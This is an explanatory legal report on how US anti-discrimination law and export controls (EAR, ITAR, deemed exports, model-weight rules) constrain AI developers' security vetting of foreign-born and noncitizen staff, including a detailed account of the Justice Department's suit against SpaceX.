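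If a developer found such a difference, it should not correct the difference by lowering the standard only for Chinese-born applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The lawful course is to change the rule for everyone, for example by accepting the extra documents from any applicant who has lived abroad.

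### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give it low priority. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact charges. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee cited that report in a letter to the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas.

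Lucas then asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach was constitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was not, because it pressures employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and background checks are "presumptively job-related".

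That would greatly help a developer with the seven-year rule, but a court might not accept it. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and the office acknowledges that Congress in 1991 overrode a Supreme Court decision that had put the burden of persuasion on workers. A presumption in the employer's favor is hard to reconcile with that history. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Courts don't have to follow the agency's view, and in *Espinoza* the Supreme Court rejected an EEOC guideline that equated citizenship discrimination with national-origin discrimination.

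The EEOC has also begun to withdraw its guidance. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency plans to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national origin and the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the White House was reviewing the plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines. The agency has already revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

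None of this repeals the statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact suits under Title VII. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or within 300 days in states such as California and New York that have their own agencies. Once the EEOC closes the charge and issues a notice of the right to sue, the worker loses the agency's free investigation but has 90 days to go to court.

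The loss may still be considerable, because an agency investigator could have demanded figures on how many Chinese-born applicants passed a developer's security review, which an outsider cannot easily obtain. A worker who proves only disparate impact can recover back pay but not compensatory or punitive damages. Disparate-impact suits over vetting are therefore most likely where many people applied for similar jobs.

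The EEOC still prioritizes enforcement against intentional discrimination. It now concentrates on employers that favor foreign workers over Americans, a major break with its past approach to national origin, according to Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias*. Some lawyers Law360 consulted think the agency overstates the problem. The agency rarely sues; Littler (2026) counted about 97 suits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September. An AI developer is more likely to hear from a rejected applicant's lawyer than to face an EEOC suit.

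### The national security exception

Title VII's national security exception will rarely apply to a developer worried about foreign intelligence. Under paragraph (g), an employer may refuse to hire someone for a position, or discharge them from it, if (1) the position, or access to the premises where the person would do any part of the work, is subject to a national security requirement under a program based on a federal statute or executive order, and (2) the person has failed to meet that requirement.

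A developer's own vetting policy does not satisfy the first condition, even if it copies every question from the federal clearance forms, because the developer itself imposes the requirement. A voluntary promise to an agency to vet staff would probably also fail, unless it was part of a program under a statute or an order.

Title VII's national security exception applies to a classified contract that requires a clearance, because executive orders govern both clearances and how contractors protect classified information. If the government revokes an engineer's clearance, the developer may remove the engineer from the classified job without violating Title VII, and courts are reluctant to second-guess the revocation. Because the exception is tied to the position, it would not justify dismissing the same engineer from a commercial project with no clearance requirement, unless that work took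 place on premises that only cleared people may enter.

The case is harder if the developer turns down the engineer, a citizen from Shanghai, for a classified job without letting her apply for a clearance, because it assumes the government would refuse her. The developer could argue that she "has not fulfilled" the requirement, which is literally true. She could reply that she never had the chance and that the developer acted on its own guess about people born in China. Her argument seems better, since the government decides clearances person by person and does not exclude citizens because of their birthplace. The developer would be safer offering her the job on condition that she obtains the clearance.

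Akin Gump says export controls may be a basis for the exception but warns that courts read it narrowly. Either way, those controls do not restrict naturalized citizens.

Paragraph (f) of Title VII, a Cold War provision, also removes protection from members of the Communist Party of the United States and of any other organization that the Subversive Activities Control Board had ordered to register. The board ceased to operate in 1973, so the provision is of little use to an employer that wants to reject members of a foreign party, such as the Chinese Communist Party. The employer may not need it, because Title VII does not protect party membership itself. But a developer that asked only Chinese-born applicants about party membership would be treating them differently based on national origin.

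### National origin as a job qualification

A different defense occasionally allows employers to select by national origin, when national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. A theater company could perhaps use it to cast a particular role. The statute allows the defense for religion, sex and national origin, but not for race, so it would not help a developer that had excluded people of Chinese ancestry because of their race.

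Courts read the defense very narrowly, and have generally required an employer to show either that nearly everyone in the excluded group would be unable to do the job safely or that it could not practicably assess people individually. A developer could cite China's law obliging citizens to assist its intelligence services, or the risk that officials will threaten relatives, but this evidence shows at most that some people face pressure. The government investigates naturalized citizens individually and clears many of them to see classified information, which makes it hard to argue that individual assessment is impossible.

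Title VII also forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference by national origin, unless the same defense applies. An advertisement that said "Native-born Americans preferred" would be unlawful even if nobody had applied.

### Section 1981 and noncitizens

An H-1B worker whom a developer rejects only for being a noncitizen may have a claim under Section 1981, but not under Title VII or Section 1324b. Section 1981 gives "all persons" in the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", and the Supreme Court has long held that this covers private employment.

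The wording comes from two Reconstruction statutes. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 protected "citizens, of every race and color", mainly to end the laws that Southern states had passed against freed slaves. In 1870 Congress changed "citizens" to "all persons" because California was restricting the rights of Chinese immigrants. Most modern courts that have considered the change conclude that it added protection against discrimination based on alienage.

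Federal appeals courts have not all agreed that Section 1981's ban on discrimination against noncitizens binds private employers. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that it does. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had held the opposite in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a case about a bank that refused credit to a noncitizen. Congress weakened that decision in 1991 by adding a sentence that protects Section 1981 rights against "nongovernmental discrimination". An employer in Texas can still cite *Bhandari*, but basing a hiring policy on it would be risky.

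Most of the leading AI developers are in California, where Ninth Circuit law applies. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sagana v. Tenorio* (2004) that Section 1981 prohibits discrimination based on alienage, and in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) it extended that protection to citizens. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized citizen who managed software projects, applied to Meta several times between 2020 and 2022. He alleged that the company rejected him because it preferred H-1B workers, whom it could pay less. The court allowed his claim to proceed.

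Meta argued that Section 1981 sets a minimum, guaranteeing everyone at least the rights of white citizens. On that view, citizens could not sue for citizenship discrimination, because they cannot have fewer rights than citizens have. The majority replied that "the same" right means an identical right, so an employer violates the section if it gives some people either more or fewer rights than citizens receive. It relied partly on a 1976 decision in which the Supreme Court let white workers sue for race discrimination despite the section's reference to "white citizens".

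Judge VanDyke dissented. He thought the text was ambiguous but Meta's reading was better, because the majority's reading makes the words "as is enjoyed by white citizens" unnecessary. He also pointed out that the 1976 decision rested largely on legislators' statements about race, which offer little evidence about citizenship. His argument has some force, and the Fifth Circuit had already rejected a similar claim by an American who worked for a British company in *Chaiffetz v. Robertson Research Holding, Ltd.* (1986). The Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between the two circuits. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss Rajaram's case after it returned to the trial court.

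The judges disagreed about whether Section 1981 protects citizens, but Meta did not dispute that it protects noncitizens, which matters more for security vetting. Suppose a developer in San Francisco limits a research job to U.S. persons, though no export rule or contract requires it. Section 1324b permits this, but an H-1B applicant could sue under Section 1981, claiming that the developer denied her the same right to contract that a citizen has.

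The developer would have a weak defense under the reasoning in *Rajaram* if it argued that it does not discriminate by alienage because it hires many noncitizens, such as permanent residents. The majority said that favoring even "some subset of noncitizens" over citizens would breach the section, so disfavoring a subset should breach it as well. An employer that refuses to sponsor any visas because of the expense and paperwork would have a better argument. A developer that already sponsors hundreds of researchers but excludes them from one team could not easily give that reason. If export controls actually forbid the access, however, the developer can say that it is obeying another federal law.

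Section 1981 is also easier to use than Title VII in several ways:

- It has no minimum number of employees, so it covers a startup with three.
- A worker can go straight to court without filing a charge, and generally has four years to do so.
- It has no cap on damages, whereas Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to a combined $300,000 even for the largest employers.
- It covers how the parties carry out a contract as well as whether they make one, so a permanent resident whom a developer bars from a project may have a claim that Section 1324b does not provide.

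In other respects, Section 1981 claims are harder to prove than Title VII claims. The worker must prove intentional discrimination, since the section does not recognize disparate impact. She must also show that the employer would have decided differently without the discrimination, not just that it was a "motivating factor." Nor does the section cover discrimination based only on birthplace. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that it covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, which the Court treated as race. The citizen from Shanghai should therefore allege under Section 1981 that the developer objected to her Chinese ancestry, and rely on Title VII for any claim about her birthplace.

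Title VII's national security exception and bona fide occupational qualification defense do not apply to Section 1981 claims. A developer that defeats a Title VII claim on either ground may still have to defend the same decision under Section 1981.

### California and New York City

State and city laws can be stricter, and federal agencies cannot relax them. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers employers with five or more staff, forbids discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin. It also covers disparate impact, regardless of what the EEOC decides to enforce. Its security exception applies only to regulations established by the United States or California, so a company's own security policy is not enough here either.

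California's employment regulations also forbid employers to discriminate based on immigration status or ask about it, unless they show by clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires them to do so. Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2023) advises employers in California not to ask about citizenship before making a conditional offer, unless they can meet that standard.

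This complicates hiring for a developer with export-controlled technology. Export controls are not immigration law, so asking early on whether an applicant is a U.S. person does not clearly fall within the exception, even though the Justice Department allows employers to ask for export purposes. Orrick suggests making the offer first, conditional on the person's ability to work within the export rules, and asking afterwards. A developer that rejected H-1B applicants only because it considered them a security risk could not cite export rules, and would be selecting by immigration status for a reason that the California regulation does not recognize.

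New York City's Human Rights Law bars employers with four or more workers from discriminating by actual or perceived "immigration or citizenship status", as well as by race and national origin. The protection extends beyond citizens and permanent residents, so a visa holder in a developer's Manhattan office has a claim that Section 1324b would not give her. New York State added citizenship and immigration status to its own law in 2022.

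The city permits an employer to ask about status, or to discriminate on that basis, where federal, state or city law requires it. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen where the law expressly allows this, as Section 1324b does. A developer in New York could therefore follow a binding export restriction but could not reserve a job for U.S. persons merely as a precaution. The city may impose a penalty of up to $250,000 for a willful violation, in addition to any damages the worker recovers.

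## What export controls require of an employer

Export controls restrict who may receive certain technology, not whom a company may hire, though employers sometimes cite them as the reason for an "Americans only" policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, states in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that the EAR "does not regulate employment matters". BIS wrote these answers before 2013 and still posts them. The Justice Department takes the same view of both the EAR and the ITAR in its fact sheet for employers, so Section 1324b's exception for discrimination required by law seldom covers such a policy.

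Export controls allow a developer to hire a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa for any job. But the developer needs a license before showing that employee any technology that it would need a license to send to China.

### How the deemed-export rule works

Suppose an engineer on a temporary visa opens a colleague's design file. To find out whether the company has just made an unlicensed export under the EAR, its lawyers would work through four questions:

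1. Is the technology controlled? Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", but this only means that BIS has jurisdiction. An employer usually needs a license only for technology on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and reasons for control. Anything else subject to the EAR is "EAR99", which an employer can usually share with its staff freely.
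2. Is the recipient a foreign person? Showing the file to a U.S. person, such as a green-card holder, is not an export.
3. To which country does the release count as an export? The EAR use the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen and keeps the Indian passport. A release to that person counts as an export to Britain.
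4. Would an export to that country need a license, and does an exception apply? Just Security notes that existing exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or hears or reads about it, so a whiteboard conversation counts, as does a download. Access to properly encrypted files is not a release if the employee has no key. The rule covers source code and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

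A person's employer can trigger a license requirement even when their nationality does not. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face special license requirements. If a developer hires someone who used to work for a listed organization, the ordinary rules apply. But if the person is only on sabbatical from it, BIS treats whatever they learn as a transfer to the organization, and the developer needs a license even for technology it could otherwise share with citizens of the organization's country. Developers should therefore ask visiting academics whether they are on leave from another organization, and which one.

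Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026), a law firm's guide for technology employers, puts the maximum civil fine per violation at roughly $374,000 or more under the EAR and over $1.2 million under the ITAR, with up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. A compliance officer who compared these penalties with the much smaller ones under Section 1324b would be tempted to exclude anyone who might be a foreign person. The law firms and manufacturers that misread the ITAR made this mistake.

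### Dual nationals and the ITAR

The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about people who have held more than one citizenship. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing military technical data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, contrasts this with the EAR's "most recent country" test.

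The difference matters most for people with a past connection to China, because the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals.

| Engineer working in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | China | China, so the State Department would normally refuse a license |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain | Britain | China and Britain, so the same refusal is likely |
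| Former Chinese citizen who became a Canadian citizen | Canada | China and Canada, so the same refusal is likely |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None; the engineer is a U.S. person | None |
| Person born in China who became a U.S. citizen | None; the engineer is a U.S. person | None |

The Canadian in the third row can see a controlled civilian design on the same terms as a colleague born in Toronto, but probably cannot see military data. To apply the ITAR correctly, an employer has to ask foreign persons about citizenships they have given up, which is close to asking about national origin. It has no such reason to ask the engineers in the last two rows.

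Developers have more flexibility at their foreign offices. If a London office may lawfully receive a technology under the EAR, it can share it with a regular employee from a third country without a separate license. The office must guard against diversion and meet one of several further conditions, such as screening the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS presumes that someone with such contacts poses a risk, but under the regulation nationality alone does not bar access. The ITAR have a similar provision, which Just Security describes as covering regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties. A Chinese citizen might therefore be able to open a file in London after an individual check, but would need a license to open it in San Francisco.

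### Which AI assets are covered

Published model weights are outside the EAR. BIS counts software and technology as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from an open website. Weights that a developer shares with a few outside testers under a confidentiality agreement are not published.

Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, but the Commerce Control List has had no entry for them since November 19, 2026. An AI developer therefore does not ordinarily need a license to let its foreign staff work with the weights of a general-purpose model. BIS can still require a particular company to get a license, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to obtain one before giving foreign persons access to two models.

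It is also unclear whether the deemed-export rule can apply to weights. BIS treated them as technology in its 2025 rule, but they are numbers used by a machine, and people can't read them the way they read source code. If weights are closer to object code, giving them to a foreign person inside the United States would not be a deemed export. Developers seldom need to settle the point because the list has no entry for weights.

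Unpublished source code for training or running models is also subject to the EAR, and whether a foreign engineer may see it depends on its classification. Research results are exempt if they arise from "fundamental research" and the researchers intend to publish them. This exemption suits universities better than AI companies. Once a developer decides to keep a result proprietary, BIS treats it as subject to the EAR. A company that reviews every paper to decide whether competitors should see it could not safely assume its unpublished drafts are exempt.

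A model's outputs may be the hardest asset to manage. A model that is not itself controlled can still produce controlled information, such as a method for making a listed chemical weapon precursor. According to Just Security, someone testing an unreleased model for chemical, biological or cyber risks may receive such information simply by running the test. The company may not know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, and an ITAR license for a Chinese national would almost certainly be refused. The article proposes keeping some employees out of weapons-related evaluations instead of barring them from the models. That seems proportionate, since most research staff never need to ask a model questions about weapons.

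### The 2025 rule on model weights

For a time, the Commerce Control List did include weights. In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would have needed a license to export them anywhere, and BIS would have presumed approval for close allies and denial for most other places. The rule excluded published weights, and also any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved.

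The rule would have done little to keep foreign employees away from model weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a group of allied countries that included the United States. The exemption applied regardless of the employee's nationality. It presumably would not have covered temporary contractors and visitors.

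Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but it did not do so until 18 months later. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule remained legally in effect, and concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The provisions on weights were still in the regulations in August 2026.

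The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the rescission in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that mainly restricts data centers serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removes entry 4E091 and took effect when it was published on November 19. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

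The government may still regulate AI models despite the rescission. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework that amounts to a licensing system for models in practice. As of mid-October, the administration had not released the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer would need to find out whether it restricts foreign staff before relying on the general rules alone.

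### Technology control plans

Companies that employ foreign persons near controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may reach the technology and on what conditions. BIS requires one with a deemed-export license application and looks for six elements:

- a commitment by management to comply
- physical security, such as separate rooms for controlled work
- information security, such as permissions that keep unlicensed staff out of particular files
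- procedures for screening personnel
- training, so that engineers know what they may not discuss with a colleague
- self-evaluation, through which the company checks whether the plan is working

In other industries, companies log who opens stored files. Just Security argues that AI developers should log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that was not in any file. Personnel screening can also go beyond legal status, with closer checks for people with more sensitive access.

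A control plan fits employment law fairly well because it governs access after hiring. But a plan that kept all Chinese-born staff away from a controlled design would exclude naturalized citizens, whom the export rules don't restrict, and would expose the company to a Title VII claim.

### Asking employees about their status

To run such a plan, an employer has to know who is a foreign person. In April 2023, when it announced its action against General Motors, the Justice Department first issued its fact sheet on how to ask, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The current version dates from March 2024.

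The department advises employers to question only people whose positions require work with export-controlled items, and to explain that they are asking to determine whether the company needs an export authorization. Employers should make clear that "U.S. person" includes more than citizens, and should not state in advertisements that export rules require a particular citizenship or immigration status.

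The fact sheet does not specify when in the hiring process to ask these questions. In a 2016 letter that Akin Gump summarizes, the department said that asking every applicant was unlikely to be discriminatory in itself. But it warned that the questions could deter refugees and asylees who misunderstood them, and could lead recruiters to make unlawful assumptions. Akin Gump suggests waiting until after a conditional offer, when fewer people have to answer. That timing also suits California's stricter rules.

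Employers must keep the export check separate from the Form I-9 check because they have different purposes. The export check usually requires proof of immigration status, but a worker may choose I-9 documents that do not reveal it. Combining the checks can therefore lead to document abuse, as in the General Motors case. The Justice Department advises employers to store the copies separately and keep export notes off the I-9, even if a worker chooses to show the same document for both checks.

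### Hiring an H-1B engineer

Suppose a developer wants an engineer to keep its training clusters running. About 5% of the job involves the design of a specialized electronic component, which the company has classified under an entry that requires a license for China. The best candidate is a Chinese citizen who holds an H-1B visa through another employer.

The company makes her a conditional offer and then asks, as it asks everyone it selects for this post, whether she is a U.S. citizen, national or permanent resident, or a refugee or asylee. She answers no, so it asks for her citizenships and any permanent residency abroad. If she had become a permanent resident of Britain after acquiring her Chinese citizenship, the company would check the license requirement for Britain instead of the one for China.

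Next, the company files its own H-1B petition for her. Buchalter notes that the petition form requires the employer to certify either that it needs no export license for the worker or that it will obtain one before giving the worker access to the technology. The company therefore has to classify its technology before it files. In this case, it certifies that it needs a license.

When she starts work, she completes the I-9 with documents of her choice. She can immediately begin the 95 percent of the job that is not export-controlled, while the control plan bars her from the component's design files and from meetings about it.

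The company then applies for the license, following the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). Each application covers one person and includes her passport, visa and work authorization, the control plan, and a letter explaining what she will do with the technology ("for research purposes" is not enough). Her résumé must give her place of birth, education, jobs, research and military service, and explain any gaps. The company would be wise to wait until this stage to collect these details, since export rules gave it no reason to ask other candidates where they were born.

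BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the license conditions. If BIS grants this license, the engineer must certify in writing that she understands its terms, and the company must report every year on her immigration and employment status. The license lasts only while her visa and work authorization remain valid. If she gets a green card, the company no longer needs the license.

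If BIS refuses the license, the company can give the component work to a colleague and keep her on the rest. Withdrawing the job would be harder to defend, because the law forbids only the release of the design. She could argue under Section 1981 that the company rejected her for being a noncitizen, or under Title VII if it had rearranged the work for engineers from other countries. The company would have a much stronger defense if the controlled design made up the whole job, because it could not lawfully give her the information the job required.

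## The Justice Department's suit against SpaceX

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, accusing it of excluding refugees and asylees by limiting its jobs to citizens and permanent residents. The suit did not challenge hiring only U.S. persons, a category that also includes refugees and asylees.

### The allegation

The Justice Department's *Complaint* alleges that from September 2018 to May 2022, SpaceX published at least 14 job advertisements and other announcements stating that it could hire only citizens and permanent residents because of ITAR. At a Georgia Tech careers fair in September 2020, a recruiter told about 719 participants in an online forum the same thing. A SpaceX engineer went further that day and wrote "Sadly must be a US citizen" about a job that did not require citizenship.

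Elon Musk, the chief executive, had been giving similar advice for years. In a 2012 video he urged foreigners who wanted to work at SpaceX to do anything they could to get a green card. In June 2020, eight days after the department notified the company of its investigation, he told his roughly 36 million Twitter followers that U.S. law required "at least a green card to be hired at SpaceX".

SpaceX's application form offered "refugee" and "asylee" as separate answers, so the company could hardly have overlooked either group. Recruiters could see each answer in a database, where they also entered a code for every rejection. They repeatedly used the code "not authorized to work/ITAR ineligible" to reject refugees and asylees, including an asylee with more than nine years of relevant engineering experience. Sometimes the notes cited immigration status even though the code did not. In June 2020,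 for example, a recruiter rejected an asylee under a code for lacking "preferred" qualifications, but the hiring manager gave the reason as "not U.S. citizen or green card".

SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in this period. Only one had identified as an asylee on the application, and none as a refugee. The company hired that asylee about four months after it learned of the investigation.

These figures would prove little if hardly any refugees and asylees had applied. SpaceX's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), filed in the company's own suit, reports that about 170 of roughly 72,000 applications to its Starbase site in Texas came from people who identified as refugees or asylees. If that share held across the company and these applicants had succeeded as often as everyone else, SpaceX would have hired about 24 of them. The estimate is rough, since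 Starbase may not be typical and SpaceX maintained that many such applicants had misstated their status, but one hire is still far below 24.

The department asked for an order requiring SpaceX to stop the practice, reconsider the people it had rejected or deterred, and hire those who were qualified, with back pay and interest. It also sought a civil penalty for each victim, which at the time could be up to $4,465. Penalties for 500 victims would therefore have totaled at most about $2.2 million. Back pay for engineers could have come to much more.

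SpaceX did not hand over the documents the investigators requested and challenged the subpoena that followed. A federal court in California enforced the subpoena in June 2021. In a similar investigation, the government may obtain the notes of an AI developer's recruiters.

### The arguments on each side

The department's case had four steps:

1. Section 1324b protects refugees and asylees from citizenship-status discrimination throughout the hiring process, including recruitment.
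2. SpaceX discouraged them from applying and rejected them because of their status, as its own announcements and rejection codes showed.
3. An employer may discriminate in this way only if the government requires it.
4. Export controls do not require it, because they do not regulate hiring and they treat refugees and asylees like citizens.

SpaceX denied discriminating but never filed an answer to the complaint, so the fullest account of its defense is in its own suit. The company argued as follows:

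1. Every SpaceX employee has access to technology that export rules control.
2. ITAR violations carry long prison terms, criminal fines of up to $1 million each and civil penalties, and could also cost the company government contracts.
3. Many applicants who call themselves refugees or asylees are neither, and are therefore foreign persons.
4. These duties, and the terms of some government contracts, strictly limit whom SpaceX can employ.

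SpaceX also said that only about 1 percent of applications led to a job and that it had hired hundreds of noncitizens, including some foreign persons for whom it had obtained government permission.

The penalties are real, but they do not justify rejecting genuine asylees. SpaceX acknowledged in a footnote that U.S. persons include refugees and asylees, which contradicts what Musk had told the public. Its best argument was that relying on an applicant's false answer about their status could put the company in breach of ITAR. But SpaceX already checked workers' documents to establish whether they were U.S. persons, so it could have made an offer and withdrawn it if the documents did not support the applicant's claim. The hundreds of noncitizens are also weak evidence for SpaceX, since they may have been mostly green-card holders, whom the department never accused it of excluding. A government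 contract could justify a restriction only for the positions it covers.

Musk responded publicly that SpaceX "was told repeatedly" that hiring anyone without permanent residence would be a crime, according to Insurance Journal's *US Sues SpaceX, Alleges Hiring Discrimination Against Asylum Seekers, Refugees* (2023). If so, the advice was wrong, and good faith is not a defense under Section 1324b.

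The Heritage Foundation's *Trying To Protect Sensitive Technology, SpaceX Gets Sued Instead* also defended SpaceX, citing the statute's provision that lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified alien. It argued that this provision alone would decide the case if SpaceX had hired equally qualified Americans. But the preference only breaks ties, and the department alleged that SpaceX did not fairly consider refugees and asylees at all.

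The department pointed out that SpaceX's jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers. The law firm WSGR warned that this could matter to companies that give all staff open access to controlled technology and so need a license for every foreign person they hire, whatever the job. An AI developer that keeps controlled source code on a network open to all staff would have the same problem, and could avoid much of it by restricting access.

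### The attack on the judges

SpaceX did not wait for a hearing. On September 15, 2023, it sued Carol Bell, the OCAHO judge assigned to the case, and her superiors in a federal court in Texas. It made four constitutional arguments:

- The Constitution requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, officials who make final decisions for the executive branch. The Attorney General had appointed Bell, yet no superior could review her decisions.
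- The President had too little power to remove her. The Attorney General needed good cause, established before a board whose own members the President could remove only for cause.
- Claims for back pay and civil penalties belong in the federal courts.
- SpaceX had a right to a jury.

Within weeks, the department tried to fix the first problem by issuing a rule on October 12 that allowed the Attorney General to review OCAHO decisions in Section 1324b cases. SpaceX replied that the rule contradicted the statute, which makes a judge's order final unless someone appeals to a federal court.

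On November 8, two days before SpaceX's answer was due, Judge Rolando Olvera halted the OCAHO case. He found that SpaceX would probably win its challenge to how OCAHO's judges are appointed, because their decisions "are not subject to review by the Attorney General", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Judge* (2023). He refused an injunction on the other three grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. He thought a court could strike out any unconstitutional limits on removing the judges and keep the rest of the system, and that SpaceX's claims to a federal court and a jury were unlikely to succeed. The jury argument has become stronger since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine for fraud are entitled to a jury.

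Both sides asked Olvera for a final judgment in 2024, but he never gave one. On January 19, 2025, the day before President Trump took office, the government's lawyers asked for a pause. A month later they asked Olvera to lift the injunction just long enough for the department to drop its case. He agreed on February 21, and the department filed its notice the same day. Judge Bell confirmed the dismissal three days later in OCAHO's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025), and on March 3 Olvera dismissed SpaceX's suit as moot. Musk was by then a senior adviser to Trump, but nothing in Bell's order indicates whether that played a part.

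The department dismissed the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims against SpaceX again. Any asylees whom SpaceX rejected were not parties to the case, but their 180-day deadline for filing charges had long passed. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, and Section 1324b did not change. Another employer with the same policy could not cite the dismissal as a ruling in its favor. It could cite Olvera's opinion on the judges, but a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

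### Earlier settlements over export controls

SpaceX was unusual in fighting. Other employers that the department accused of misusing export rules had settled, usually for modest sums.

| Employer | Conduct the department alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance (2018) | Excluded noncitizens and dual citizens from 36 document-review positions | $132,000 |
| Honda Aircraft (2019) | Restricted about 25 job postings by citizenship status | $44,626 |
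| Arnold & Porter and its staffing agency (2019) | Screened out noncitizens and dual citizens from a document-review project | $56,500 |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2021) | Reserved 12 mechanics' jobs for citizens | $37,008 |
| General Motors (2023) | Required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport | $365,000 |

The two law firms excluded people whom SpaceX would have accepted, including Americans with a second passport. According to the Justice Department, Clifford Chance also removed three people from the project after it had begun. But Clifford Chance's restriction lasted about three months, while the department accused SpaceX of applying its rule across the company for more than three years.

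Clifford Chance paid about $3,700 for each position and Aerojet about $3,100. Employers had little reason to litigate over such small sums, so the settlements left the department's reading of the export rules untested. Among federal appeals courts, the D.C. Circuit came closest to considering it in *Temitope Ogunrinu v. OCAHO* (2023), the case of the lawyer who lost a short assignment at Arnold & Porter. The court agreed that the firm and its agency had discriminated unlawfully because of a mistake about ITAR, but neither had disputed this. The department's position therefore rests mainly on the wording of the regulations, which is clear enough that a contrary ruling seems unlikely.

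### A rule that admits every U.S. person

Suppose an AI developer limits a job protecting model weights to U.S. persons and defines that term correctly. An asylee from Iran can apply, but a British researcher on an H-1B visa cannot. The department's theory against SpaceX would not apply to this policy, because the policy excludes no one whom Section 1324b protects from citizenship-status discrimination.

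The developer could still make mistakes in carrying it out. WSGR notes that the rules on foreign investment generally treat anyone without U.S. citizenship as a "foreign person", so a definition copied from an agreement with CFIUS could exclude green-card holders as well as asylees. A recruiter who accepted only a U.S. passport or a green card as proof would also exclude many refugees and asylees, because they do not receive green cards with their status.

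The researcher on the H-1B visa could sue under Section 1981, and courts have disagreed about rules much like this one. In one such case, David Rodriguez applied for an internship at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. He had a temporary work permit under DACA, a program for people who came to the country unlawfully as children. The company automatically rejected noncitizens unless they were permanent residents, refugees or asylees, which is almost exactly the export-control definition of a U.S. person. In June 2020 Judge Kathleen Williams let the case go forward. She wrote that the policy "explicitly singled out non-citizens" by asking whether applicants were citizens or nationals, according to MALDEF (2020), a civil rights organization that represented Rodriguez. The company later settled for $1.5 million, according to *$1.5 Million Settlement Reached in DACA Class Action Hiring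 Discrimination Case* (2021) by Outten & Golden, which also represented him.

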